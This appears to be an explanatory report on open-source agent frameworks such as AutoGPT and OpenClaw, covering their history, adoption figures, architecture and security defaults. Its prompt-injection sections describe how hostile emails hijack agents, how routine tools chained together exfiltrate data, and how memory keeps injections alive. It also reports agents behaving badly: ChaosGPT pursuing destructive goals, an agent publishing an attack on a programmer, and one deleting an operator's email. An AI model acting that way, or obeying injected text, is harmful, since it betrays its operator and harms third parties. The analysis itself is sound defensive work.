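# Hobbyist and Open-Source Developers of Autonomous AI Agents as Risk-Takers

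## Open-source agents from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. If someone asks a chatbot to move a meeting, it drafts an email for them to copy and send, whereas an agent with access to their mailbox sends the email, reads the reply and changes the calendar. Many agents also work when nobody is talking to them, following a standing instruction such as watching the inbox for letters from a child's school. They start up on a timer or when a message comes in.

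A language model can do none of this on its own, since it only takes in and produces text. It needs an agent framework, which is software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and memory, and carries out the actions it chooses. TechRadar's *Qu'est-ce qu'OpenClaw ?* describes OpenClaw, the best-known framework of 2026, as software of this kind. The model does the reasoning, and OpenClaw lets it read and write files, send messages, browse the web and run scripts. Training a leading model takes a company with data centres, but a single programmer can write a framework. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian developer behind OpenClaw, wrote his first version in about an hour, by his own account in trend's *Chancen der KI* (2026).

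The choices of four parties determine how much harm an agent can do. In an example from the OpenClaw project's blog, a man's brother texts to ask which iPad the man bought for their father, and the man tells his agent to find out and reply. The agent searches his email for the receipt and sends the brother the answer. The model provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trained the model and rents out access to it. That training largely determines how the model reacts if an email contains strange instructions. The framework author wrote and published the software, and decided whether the agent must ask before it sends anything. A skill author may have written the skill, an add-on of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches the agent how to search a mailbox. The operator, in this case the man, installed the agent, connected the email and messaging accounts, and set the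 task.

One person can hold several of these roles, and the entry requirements are low, since anyone who can write clear instructions can write a skill. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, published his personal set-up for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under the name gstack. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it as a set of 15 specialised roles, including a security officer and a release engineer, each in the form of a text command.

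Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and run the model without its provider's involvement. The provider decided what the model learned, but after release it cannot suspend a user, watch for misuse or take the model back.

Model companies sometimes delay, limit or refuse to release autonomous features or the models behind them. This restraint may achieve little if an individual then publishes free software that supplies the missing autonomy. In January 2026, Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, argued in IBM's *OpenClaw* that the OpenClaw project challenged the assumption that one provider must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security, and that building agents with true autonomy is "not limited to large enterprises". Evidence since 2023 supports her view of who can write an agent framework, but gives less support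 to the idea that a framework is enough.

### The agents of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. About two weeks later Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, published AutoGPT, a free program that connected the new model to web search and a folder of files. The operator typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT then ran in a loop, prompting the model for the next step and carrying it out. By default it waited for the operator to approve each step, but in "continuous mode" it ran without approval.

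Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released BabyAGI, a program of about 140 lines, within days of AutoGPT's release. In each cycle, one call to the model carried out the first task on a list, a second proposed new tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list. The original BabyAGI was more a precursor to today's agents than an example of one, because it could only write plans and text about them and had no tools for acting on the outside world.

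In early April 2023, about a week after AutoGPT appeared, an anonymous user launched ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT running in continuous mode with five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, and made a note of it. Its only other actions were trying to recruit a second AI model as a helper, which declined, and posting threats on Twitter, which later suspended the account.

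Within days of the release of the first popular agent framework, an operator turned off the approval prompts and gave an agent the worst goals they could think of. The framework had no safeguard to prevent this, and the public was protected mostly by the agent's incompetence. People usually tell the story as a joke, but the ease of misusing an agent this way later became a more serious problem.

The well-meant agents of that spring did little better. AutoGPT could write a simple file or collect search results into a short market summary. On longer jobs it tended to repeat steps, lose track of its goal or declare success too early. Longer jobs are harder because errors compound. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the job, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When each step is 95 per cent reliable, a 50-step job works about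 8 times in 100. At 99 per cent, it works about 60 times in 100. Agents can beat these odds by noticing and repairing their mistakes, but those of 2023 seldom did.

The agents were also expensive to run. The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, and at launch it cost 3 US cents per thousand tokens read and 6 per thousand written. A step that used the full 8,000 tokens cost roughly 25 cents, so 50 such steps cost more than $12, even if they made no progress on the task. AutoGPT received over 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, within about a month, but most of the people who tried it had stopped using it by the summer. Richards's project later became a platform for building automated workflows, and Nakajima eventually moved the original BabyAGI code to an archive.

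### OpenClaw, from weekend project to foundation

Steinberger started working on agents as a hobbyist with money and time. He had founded PSPDFKit, a company that makes document software, sold it to an investor in 2021 and taken three years off, according to trend. The first entry in OpenClaw's public code history dates from 24 November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) later ran a script over that history to trace every name the project had carried. The software began as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages from the command line, and became an agent in under four weeks. On 3 December it was renamed CLAWDIS and described as a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents". By 19 December the description was "Personal AI Assistant".

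In early January 2026 the project took the name Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's lawyers objected, and on 27 January, after a 5 a.m. brainstorm with its users, the project became Moltbot. On 30 January it became OpenClaw. In the post announcing the last change, Steinberger wrote that his weekend project had passed 100,000 GitHub stars, drawn 2 million visitors in a week, and grown beyond what he could maintain alone. He was still working out how to pay anyone to help.

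Much of this attention arrived within days. *Agents Unleashed* traces it to a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January. Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents posted to one another, opened at about the same time and gave newspapers posts to quote. By mid-February, the buyer of the $70 million ai.com domain was advertising a version of OpenClaw as easy and secure, though Willison noted that visitors could so far only reserve a user name. On 2 March, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks (copies of the code that other people can change). People in Shenzhen queued that month to have the software installed, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*.

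Companies were already selling agent services such as Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus when OpenClaw appeared, as Xataka points out. Steinberger's version was free, ran on the operator's own machine, and took instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, which people already used every day. It asked for broad permissions, meaning standing access to files, accounts or the command line without approval of each action. Its basic design, a model in a loop with tools and memory, was the same as AutoGPT's. Models had improved enormously between the two projects, which is probably the main reason AutoGPT became a curiosity while demand for OpenClaw sold out the larger versions of the Mac mini, the small computer many operators bought to run it. Individuals built both frameworks, but the design became useful only when companies supplied models capable of using it.

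In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to a foundation. By the summer the OpenClaw Foundation was an American non-profit with ten named full-time staff, and it had promised to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. According to the OpenClaw post that introduced the foundation, the University of Michigan was its largest donor, OpenAI was another major one, and Steinberger would keep making the decisions, especially the technical ones. So hobbyists no longer ran the core of the field's most prominent hobby project, though the project was as open as before to people outside that core.

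The foundation behind OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. The project had published 106 releases in its first 230 days and then nothing for almost seven weeks. According to the OpenClaw team, the new version contained the work of 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. The main aim was to make installation easier. For earlier versions, operators had to get an access key from a model provider and edit settings on the command line. Version 2.0 looks for what the computer already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription or a model stored on the machine, and completes the set-up in conversation. The difficulty of installing earlier versions had kept out many people who could not judge what they were installing, and version 2.0 keeps out fewer of them.

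### Derivatives, rivals and the position in autumn 2026

OpenClaw's licence permits copying and its idea is simple, so similar programs soon appeared. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in February that he distrusted OpenClaw but loved the concept, and he began using "Claws" as the name for the whole class of software. Willison recorded the remark, along with Karpathy's interest in NanoClaw, a much smaller program whose code one person could hope to read through. Large companies then released their own products, some of which run OpenClaw's code while others only resemble it.

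| Product | Maker | What it is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | Independent project | Small open-source alternative with a core of about 4,000 lines | Willison |
| Hermes Agent | Nous Research | Separate open-source agent for an operator's own machine | Xataka |
| NemoClaw | NVIDIA | OpenClaw packaged with NVIDIA's open models and a restricted environment to run in | OpenClaw |
| Microsoft Scout | Microsoft | Always-on agents for businesses, built with OpenClaw technology | OpenClaw |
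| MiMo Claw, ThinQ Claw | Xiaomi, LG | Agents built directly on OpenClaw | Xataka |
| Gemini Spark | Google | Google's own autonomous agent | Xataka |
| Dots | OpenAI | Persistent agents that run on OpenAI's servers | Xataka |

Hermes Agent is OpenClaw's most important rival for hobbyists. Nous Research published it in late February with a one-line installation, a built-in sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) and a check on dangerous commands. Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* put Hermes at 239,000 stars and OpenClaw at 388,000. *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that Hermes gained nearly 9,000 stars a week in the last two weeks of August, while OpenClaw gained about 800. If both rates held, Hermes would overtake OpenClaw in a little over four months.

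The same commentary reports that visits to OpenClaw fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million in April and to under 10 million before version 2.0. It attributes the decline to better competitors, unstable software and Anthropic's decision to stop covering OpenClaw use under Claude subscriptions, which raised costs for many operators. Steinberger admitted in August that he had stopped using OpenClaw for a time.

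The project was still active in the autumn. The foundation kept publishing new versions, and the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* list full backups and a way to find installed skills. It also presented OpenClaw Enterprise, a version for organisations that want central control and audit records. OpenAI had started that work and handed it over, and IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* describes it as suitable only for internal trials until its first full release. Techzine judged that the excitement had gone for good and that what only OpenClaw once did was now available everywhere. That wide availability matters more for risk than the lost excitement, because an operator who leaves OpenClaw for Hermes still has an agent, very likely one with the same accounts.

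### What stars, downloads and installations count

A GitHub star is a bookmark that any account can add with one click, without downloading anything. Few people later withdraw their stars, and uninstalling the software does not remove them. The star count therefore records how many accounts liked the look of a project at some point, and AutoGPT's 100,000 stars show how little that can mean. When OpenClaw had 145,000 stars in early February, HotNews.ro's *Ce este OpenClaw, numele care stârnește entuziasm și temeri* (2026), relaying CNBC's reporting, cautioned that the number of active users was unclear. By April, 虎嗅网 reports, Chinese programmers who had charged to install OpenClaw in people's homes in February were charging to remove it.

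Even the star figures need careful reading. 虎嗅网 gives an average of 5,900 new stars a day for February and March. Added to the 100,000 stars of late January, that would make almost 450,000 by the end of March, well above the total that Techzine found five months later. The average probably describes only the busiest weeks, so although there has certainly been a decline since then, it is unclear how steep it was.

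Downloads track use more closely, but they can overstate or understate it. Many machines get OpenClaw through npm, a public store of JavaScript packages that counts every download, including those for updates and automated tests. According to 虎嗅网, weekly downloads peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March and had fallen back to their pre-boom level by the end of August. But OpenClaw was issuing about three releases a week in the spring, so if every installation had fetched every release, fewer than 500,000 installations could have produced the peak. The weeks without a release before version 2.0 would also have lowered the count, even if nobody had stopped using OpenClaw. People who use a copy hosted on a company's servers may not add to the count at all.

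Installations are harder still to count because there is no public register. Researchers can scan the internet for exposed instances, which are installed agents with a control interface reachable from outside. Techzine reports that such scans found tens of thousands in January and hundreds of thousands two months later. The scans miss every agent behind an ordinary home router, and they can include machines that someone set up for an afternoon and forgot. Xataka's reviewer, an enthusiast, has installed and abandoned several OpenClaw agents.

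The foundation's launch post claimed a much larger number, "4.5 million new claws being born every week". The OpenClaw team did not explain what it had counted, so the figure is of no use for estimating risk. It is about three times the peak weekly npm downloads, so it can hardly be the number of new installations through npm. It might include hosted copies, or every new agent that an existing installation creates. Counting every agent would inflate the total quickly, because one operator can run many. Steinberger told trend that about 50 were working for him during the interview.

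An active agent, for that purpose, is one that is running now, has a model to call and has access to something important. None of the published figures measures how many such agents there are. Model providers could count some of them from the requests they receive, but each provider sees only its own traffic, and none sees open-weight models running on operators' own computers. The most telling evidence on organisations comes from the foundation, which has an incentive to report a large number. IT-Administrator reports that, almost a year after the first release, the foundation conceded that few organisations run persistent agents and that many IT departments ban them. There is no comparable estimate for private operators.

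## How a framework gives a model broad permissions

Agent frameworks all turn text into action in much the same way. The model outputs the name of an action and its details in a fixed format, and ordinary code reads that output and carries the action out. AutoGPT's loop of 2023 fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
memory = empty
repeat:
    prompt = goals + memory + list of available actions
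    plan, action = model(prompt)
    if action is "finish": stop
    if continuous mode is off:
        show the action to the operator
        wait for approval, feedback or "quit"
    result = run(action)
    memory = memory + action + result
```

On each pass the model receives the operator's goals, a record of events so far and a list of possible actions, and returns a plan and one action. When AutoGPT paused for approval, the operator could also type a correction, quit, or approve a chosen number of steps in advance.

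Most of the danger comes from the last two lines. `run(action)` executes with the permissions of whoever started the program, so the model can do whatever that person can do on the computer, unless the framework limits it. The final line copies the result into memory and so into the next prompt. If the action was to open a web page, that prompt now contains a stranger's text alongside the operator's goals.

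OpenClaw runs the same loop with far more actions, far more text from strangers, and several ways to start when the operator is away.

### The parts of OpenClaw

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides the software into seven components. The model is one of them, and an operator can swap one provider's model for another's without changing the rest.

The gateway is a program that runs all the time on the operator's computer or on a rented server. It keeps connections open to WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging services. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than twenty such services. When a message comes in, the gateway checks the sender, adds the text to the right conversation, passes it to the model and returns the answer to the same app. It also holds the credentials (passwords,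 keys and login tokens) for the accounts the operator has connected.

A framework gives the model a list of actions it can take, called tools. These usually give it access to files, messages and web pages, and companion apps on phones and Macs add the camera, screen recording and location. The command line matters most because it lets an agent do almost anything the operator's user account can do, including things nobody wrote a tool for.

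According to the security company Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw needs access to the computer's files, passwords and API secrets, and the browser's history and cookies to work as designed (*OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*). The company sells protection against the risks of such access, and an operator can install OpenClaw with much less. But an agent with little access can do little more than a chatbot. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that this is the basic tension in such systems, since more access makes them more interesting and more dangerous.

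The model retains nothing between calls, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in text files and inserts them into the prompt. A file called SOUL.md describes the agent's voice and personality, AGENTS.md contains its operating rules, and other files hold lasting facts such as the name of the operator's dentist. An agent can usually edit these files with the same tool it uses on any other file, so it can rewrite its own standing instructions. MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, had a SOUL.md of this kind. The agent starts work in the folder that holds these files, called the workspace, but it can also work outside it. OpenClaw's documentation describes the workspace as "not a hard sandbox".

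Skills also consist largely of text. Wang and colleagues describe a skill as containing instructions, any scripts, and a label that helps the model recognise when the skill applies. A skill works through the agent's tools, so it needs no permissions of its own, and a malicious skill can use everything the agent has.

OpenClaw relies on three other features to make an agent act while its operator is asleep. Scheduled tasks start the agent at a set time, and a "heartbeat" wakes it at regular intervals to check whether anything needs attention. Webhooks are addresses to which another service can send a notice, so that a new email can start the agent immediately. Only the agent's owner can create scheduled tasks through chat, and OpenClaw's documentation says no setting can override this rule.

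### From an incoming email to a completed action

Suppose an operator has told her agent to handle appointment changes and let her know afterwards. Her dentist emails that Tuesday's check-up has to move and offers Wednesday at ten or Thursday at three. The table's route from Gmail to the agent follows OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*, an unofficial copy of the project's instructions.

| Step | Permission used | Where a person could stop it |
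|---|---|---|
| Google announces the new email, and a helper program passes it to the gateway's webhook | Reading the mailbox | During set-up, by limiting which mail reaches the agent |
| The gateway sends the email to the model, together with the standing instruction and the memory files | Sharing private text with the model provider | During set-up, by choosing a model that runs on her own machine |
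| The model requests this week's calendar, and the framework fetches it | Running a command, reading the calendar | At an approval prompt, if she has switched prompts on |
| The model picks Thursday and writes an acceptance, and the framework sends it | Running a command, sending email in her name | At an approval prompt, the last chance before the practice has her answer |
| The framework moves the calendar entry | Running a command, changing the calendar | At an approval prompt, or later by moving the entry back |
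| The agent reports to her on Telegram | Sending chat messages | Too late for the email, though she can write to the practice again |

With OpenClaw's default settings, none of the approval prompts appear. She had already given the agent broad access weeks earlier, when she connected her Google account. In the chip maker Qualcomm's (2026) set-up guide, a single Google login connects the agent to the calendar, contacts, documents, stored files, email and spreadsheets. The dentist's email required only two of those six services, but the agent had access to all six regardless of what the email contained.

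The agent can get this wrong without any attacker. The model might overlook a clash with someone else's calendar, or accept a cancellation fee mentioned in the last line of the email. It can also lose an instruction, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the framework replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit a rule such as "ask before you delete anything". Ying and colleagues blame this mechanism for a widely reported case in which an agent deleted its operator's email. A written rule works only while it is in the prompt and the model follows it. Without permission to delete, the agent could not have deleted the email even if it had lost the rule.

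### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

Now suppose a stranger sends an email containing an instruction for the agent to look up something private and send it on. This is called prompt injection. The email arrives by the same route as the dentist's and ends up in the same prompt.

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. For example, a well-written program sends a database the command and the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model receives the operator's instruction, the memory files and the email as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect its output. Model providers train their models to prioritize the operator's words and ignore orders found in documents. The models usually do so, but an attacker can exploit the exceptions.

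The model also can't ignore what the email asks for, because the operator wants the agent to act on messages like the dentist's offer of Thursday at three. The model has to judge from the meaning of the text which requests she would want it to act on, and an attacker can phrase a harmful request to resemble a welcome one.

OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers that label it as untrusted, which helps only if the model treats the text that way. It also removes certain character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn, which would let a stranger's text pass for the operator's. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that rely on this confusion. Removing the sequences fixes only this specific vulnerability.

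Better models resist prompt injection better. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5 per cent of attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8.5 per cent. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. But the strict scoring leaves out every hijack that a user could have noticed, and even at a rate of 0.5 per cent the risk grows with the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one in a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The page also cites success rates above 80 per cent for human attackers who adapt to the defence they face. An ordinary operator is unlikely to attract that much effort,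 but an attacker could send one successful text to thousands of inboxes.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can access and do. Willison calls the worst combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, from Sophos, applies the term to OpenClaw. Untrusted content lets a stranger give the agent instructions, and outside communication lets the agent send private data to that stranger. If any of the three is missing, the injection can't leak private data. The agent in the dentist example has all three, as would almost any useful email assistant.

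Removing one of the three prevents most data theft but not other damage, because an agent that cannot send anything can still delete files. The third element is also hard to remove completely, because anything that contacts another computer can carry information out. This includes a web browser, since each page request contains text that the agent chose.

Tools that are safe individually can be harmful in sequence. Reading a file, compressing it and uploading it are all routine steps, but together they can be used to steal data. Ying and colleagues argue that a filter that inspects each step separately will miss the theft. Memory can also make prompt injections last. If an agent saves a sentence from a stranger's email as a fact or a preference, that sentence appears in later prompts even after the email is gone.

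The OpenClaw team advises operators to give untrusted mail to a second agent that has no tools, and to pass only its summary to the main agent. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the summary can repeat what the sender wrote. It also takes some work to set up, because OpenClaw opens a new conversation for each incoming Gmail message but lets the agent in that conversation keep all its tools, and by default any agent can send messages to any other.

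### What is on by default

In January 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) called running an agent with a command line "spicy" and warned that no set-up was "perfectly secure". By October, it opened by saying that the software "ships with conservative defaults" and that operators who kept to them were "in good shape".

The newer wording has some basis. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. In group chats, the agent reacts only in groups on the operator's list, and usually only when someone mentions it. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that, since version 2.0, the guided set-up halts if it would put an agent on a network without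 a login. This addresses the exposed instances that Krebs on Security (2026) and others reported in the spring. However, OpenClaw's ready-made container images still accept outside connections by default, and the operator has to add the login.

All these settings control who can talk to the agent. The defaults for what the agent can do are much looser. According to a September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off and commands run directly on the operator's machine without prompting the operator. An agent that can send messages is also allowed to send them to conversations and chat apps other than the one it is working in.

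OpenClaw's security documentation defends the lack of confirmation prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." The reasoning is that OpenClaw serves one trusted person on their own computer, and a command line does not ask its owner to confirm every command either. This would be a good argument if every instruction came from the owner, but the project's own page on prompt injection explains that any email, web page or attachment the agent reads can carry instructions, even if only the owner can message it. A stranger blocked by the pairing code on WhatsApp can still write to an inbox that the agent watches.

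Version 2.0 did not change this. The Register reviewed it the day after its release and pointed out that the sandbox was still off by default, and that the new store for secrets such as passwords and API keys did not encrypt them on disk. Its reviewer concluded that the release made OpenClaw available to more people without making it secure by default. TechSpot also noted that sandboxing remained off, but credited the release with several improvements. The software now masks requests for credentials, which keeps secrets out of the chat history and the model's prompt, and operators can fetch them from the password manager 1Password instead.

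An agent can often read a password that was never in its prompt. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that anything in the program's main folder may contain secrets or private data. That folder includes WhatsApp credentials, login tokens and full transcripts of past sessions. The page recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the data if a laptop is stolen, but while the owner is logged in, the agent and every other program running under her account can read the files. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes an optional feature that replaces the actual keys in the settings with references. OpenClaw's documentation says the agent can still use its ordinary file tool to read an old copy of a key if one remains in a file within reach.

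The other main addition in 2.0, shared sessions, lets several people watch or direct the same agent. Help Net Security reports that the developers do not regard the access controls as a security boundary. An operator who invites a colleague to watch is therefore relying on that colleague's good behaviour more than the available roles suggest.

A careful operator can close most of these gaps. The project publishes a strict configuration that blocks the agent from using the command line, the file system and scheduled tasks, and leaves it little beyond messaging. This is a sensible starting point, but the agent that moved the dental appointment could not have done so with these settings, because it reached the calendar and the mailbox by running commands. Each permission the operator restores to make the agent useful brings back part of the risk.

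### NanoClaw and the limits of a container

NanoClaw, OpenClaw's much smaller rival, isolates agents by default, while OpenClaw operators have to find the sandbox and turn it on. NanoClaw runs each agent inside a container, a walled-off environment in which the agent sees only the folders that the operator has attached. If the model runs a destructive command, it can destroy only what is in the container and those folders. An operator would have to dismantle this isolation to run NanoClaw without it. VentureBeat compared the two after OpenClaw 2.0 came out and judged that NanoClaw gave attackers less to attack and might suit organisations that want a narrower boundary.

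OpenClaw's sandbox is strict when turned on. By default, it has no network access, and programs inside it cannot change system files or run with administrator rights. However, the gateway and the credentials stay outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes it as a way to limit the damage "when the model does something dumb" and adds that the boundary is imperfect.

A container protects the computer but not the operator's online accounts, which hold much of what the operator stands to lose. If an agent has permission to send email as its operator, someone who hijacks it can use that permission from inside even the best container available. In addition to using a container, NVIDIA's NemoClaw controls the agent's connections. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the destinations NemoClaw allows by default,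 and the operator must approve any others. The default list includes Telegram and GitHub, which people use to send text to one another, so data can still get out through them.

Sophos concluded that people can run OpenClaw "safely" (Sophos's quotation marks) only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. That setup would work well for studying the software, but it rules out nearly everything people install it for.

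### How often people approve without looking

Approval prompts could catch actions that containers miss, since a person who sees that the agent is about to email a stranger can say no. But the prompts only work if people read them. The best public figures on this are Anthropic's, for its coding agent, Claude Code.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that people let Claude Code act without approval more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. The paper interprets this as a sign that people move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when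 something looks wrong. The following month, when Anthropic introduced a mode in which a second model screens the agent's actions, it reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts.

The 93 per cent approval rate does not show how many people read what they approved, because most requests from a coding agent are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. It does show that a prompt rarely changes what the agent does. Someone who has approved nearly every request has little reason to study the next one, and a dangerous request will probably look much like the others.

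Claude Code's users differ from OpenClaw's. Many of them are programmers sitting at a screen, working on code that they can restore from an earlier version. An OpenClaw operator may see a request on a phone while shopping, and the request may be to send an email, which cannot be undone. Personal stakes could make OpenClaw operators more careful than the programmers, but many of them cannot judge the commands they are shown, and watching an agent in order to interrupt it does not work when the agent runs overnight.

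Asking for approval less often, at better moments, might help more than asking about everything. OpenClaw 2.0 reduces the number of requests by letting users approve an automated task once. According to TechSpot, that approval expires when the task starts to behave differently. The operator in the dentist example could let the agent read her calendar freely and have it ask only before it sends an email. She would have to set that up herself, because by default the agent sends the email without asking.

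## What framework authors and operators stand to lose

A company that releases a harmful agent can lose customers and investors. An individual who publishes a framework from home, or leaves an agent running on a spare computer, may have neither. Some of these people have nothing to make them careful, but many have a reputation they want to keep. This restrains them only if other people can connect the harm with their name, and if the people whose opinion they value care about that kind of harm.

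### How reputation restrains a company

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked why a firm keeps up the quality of its goods when buyers cannot judge it before they pay and no court enforces the promise. They argued that a firm can cheat its customers only once, because buyers notice the poor quality afterwards, the news spreads, and the firm loses the extra profit that trusted firms earn.

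In a simplified version of their model, a firm with a trusted name earns extra profit of π a year, the interest rate is *r*, and the firm could gain *g* once by cheating. Staying honest is more profitable as long as π/*r* is greater than *g*. For example, suppose a software company could save $200,000 by skipping its security tests, and its good name brings in $30,000 a year in extra profit. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the name is worth $300,000, so the company should pay for the tests.

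A framework author who gives the software away earns no extra profit from sales, so π is zero and Klein and Leffler's argument gives the author no reason to test anything. But programmers who write free software do care about their reputations, and *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) explains why. Their work later brings job offers, shares in companies and easier access to investors, as well as the respect of other programmers. Open-source code is good evidence of a programmer's ability because anyone can read it and see who wrote it.

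Employers and investors look for ability, and a widely used framework demonstrates it even if the framework is unsafe. Suppose that releasing a framework brings its author a benefit *b* and strangers an expected harm *H*, and that the author bears a fraction *s* of that harm as lost reputation. A purely selfish author releases it whenever *b* is greater than *sH*. If *s* is one hundredth, that author has no reason to hold back until the expected harm reaches a hundred times the benefit. Most authors are not that selfish, and free software does a great deal of good that its authors never profit from. But an author who holds back out of conscience gives up the fame, and the strangers they protected never find out.

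Companies have a weaker form of the same problem. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a firm for harming them, and a customer whose assistant works well has little reason to cancel because it insulted someone else. But the person it insulted at least knows which company to complain about.

### What a named author risks

Peter Steinberger had more to lose than most hobbyists when OpenClaw took off. He had already built and sold a software company, and journalists named him in nearly every article about the project. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, called OpenClaw's risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default", according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026).

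Steinberger responded to security concerns. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported at the end of January that Steinberger had made hardening the software his top priority, that the project was adding maintainers (people who review and approve changes to the code), and that the latest renaming had come with dozens of security changes. This is how an author who cares about his reputation would behave.

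Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* gives a less flattering account. The researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills from one attacker in OpenClaw's public catalogue and contacted Steinberger, who reportedly replied that security "isn't really something that he wants to prioritize". The remark is second-hand, and Aikido sells security software. Both accounts could be true if Steinberger felt responsible for his own program but less so for add-ons that strangers uploaded.

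OpenAI hired him despite the criticism. One hire proves little about employers in general, and he had already sold a company, so he may not have been thinking about jobs at all. But the hire fits Lerner and Tirole's account, in which the market rewards visible skill.

Fame did bring Steinberger trouble. According to Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger*, he publicly asked cryptocurrency promoters to stop harassing him after some of them grabbed the renamed project's X account, and he asked for help recovering his GitHub account. But a perfectly secure agent with the same audience would have attracted the same people, so this kind of trouble gives an author no reason to write safer software.

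### Whether a warning counts as care

OpenClaw's makers warned people about it, often bluntly. During installation, operators saw a notice that it was "a hobby project and still in beta" and that a bad prompt could trick it into doing unsafe things. *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, a post on a Chinese programming site, reproduces the text. The makers told anyone uncomfortable with basic security not to run the software, or to get experienced help before giving the agent tools. Padmanabhan retells a mishap from the project's own documentation, in which a user casually asked the assistant to list the files in his home directory and it posted the whole list in a group chat.

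One of the most senior maintainers, known as Shadow, was just as direct on Discord, writing that for anyone who could not use a command line, OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*, a news article from late January 2026, quotes the message, along with Steinberger's reminder that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection. In February, Colin Shea-Blymyer, the researcher who spoke to Fortune, similarly advised that average users might want to stay away.

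Few companies tell most of the public not to use their product. A company that did would lose sales, while a developer of free software would lose only some users who weren't paying. Working without pay weakens one incentive to be careful, but it also makes it easier to be honest about who should not use the software.

Whether an honest warning amounts to care depends on what else the author could have done. Steinberger could not fix prompt injection, because the weakness lies in the models. He could limit what a hijacked agent was able to do. Beyond that, short of not publishing, he could do little more than warn users clearly. But Aikido reports that early versions accepted connections from any network address by default, which left tens of thousands of agents on cloud servers open to the internet. An author can easily fix such a setting once for everybody. If he only warns about it, he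 mostly passes the work and the blame to thousands of operators, who must each read the warning, understand it and change the setting themselves, and some of them will not do so.

The warnings also failed to keep away the people they were meant for. The crowds who queued in Shenzhen in March to have OpenClaw installed presumably included many people who could not have installed it themselves. In August, version 2.0 simplified the set-up, making OpenClaw accessible to the people Shadow had tried to turn away.

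A warning on the installation screen can only help someone who reads it. An operator who clicks past it has at least accepted a risk to their own files, but the people who receive the agent's emails, or whose projects it writes to, have never seen the warning.

### Skill authors with disposable names

Most users may not know Shadow's real name, but Shadow has earned a reputation under the nickname by doing visible work for the project and gaining the trust of other maintainers. Anyone who lost that standing would have to earn it again under a new name, so Shadow has a reason to behave much as a named author would.

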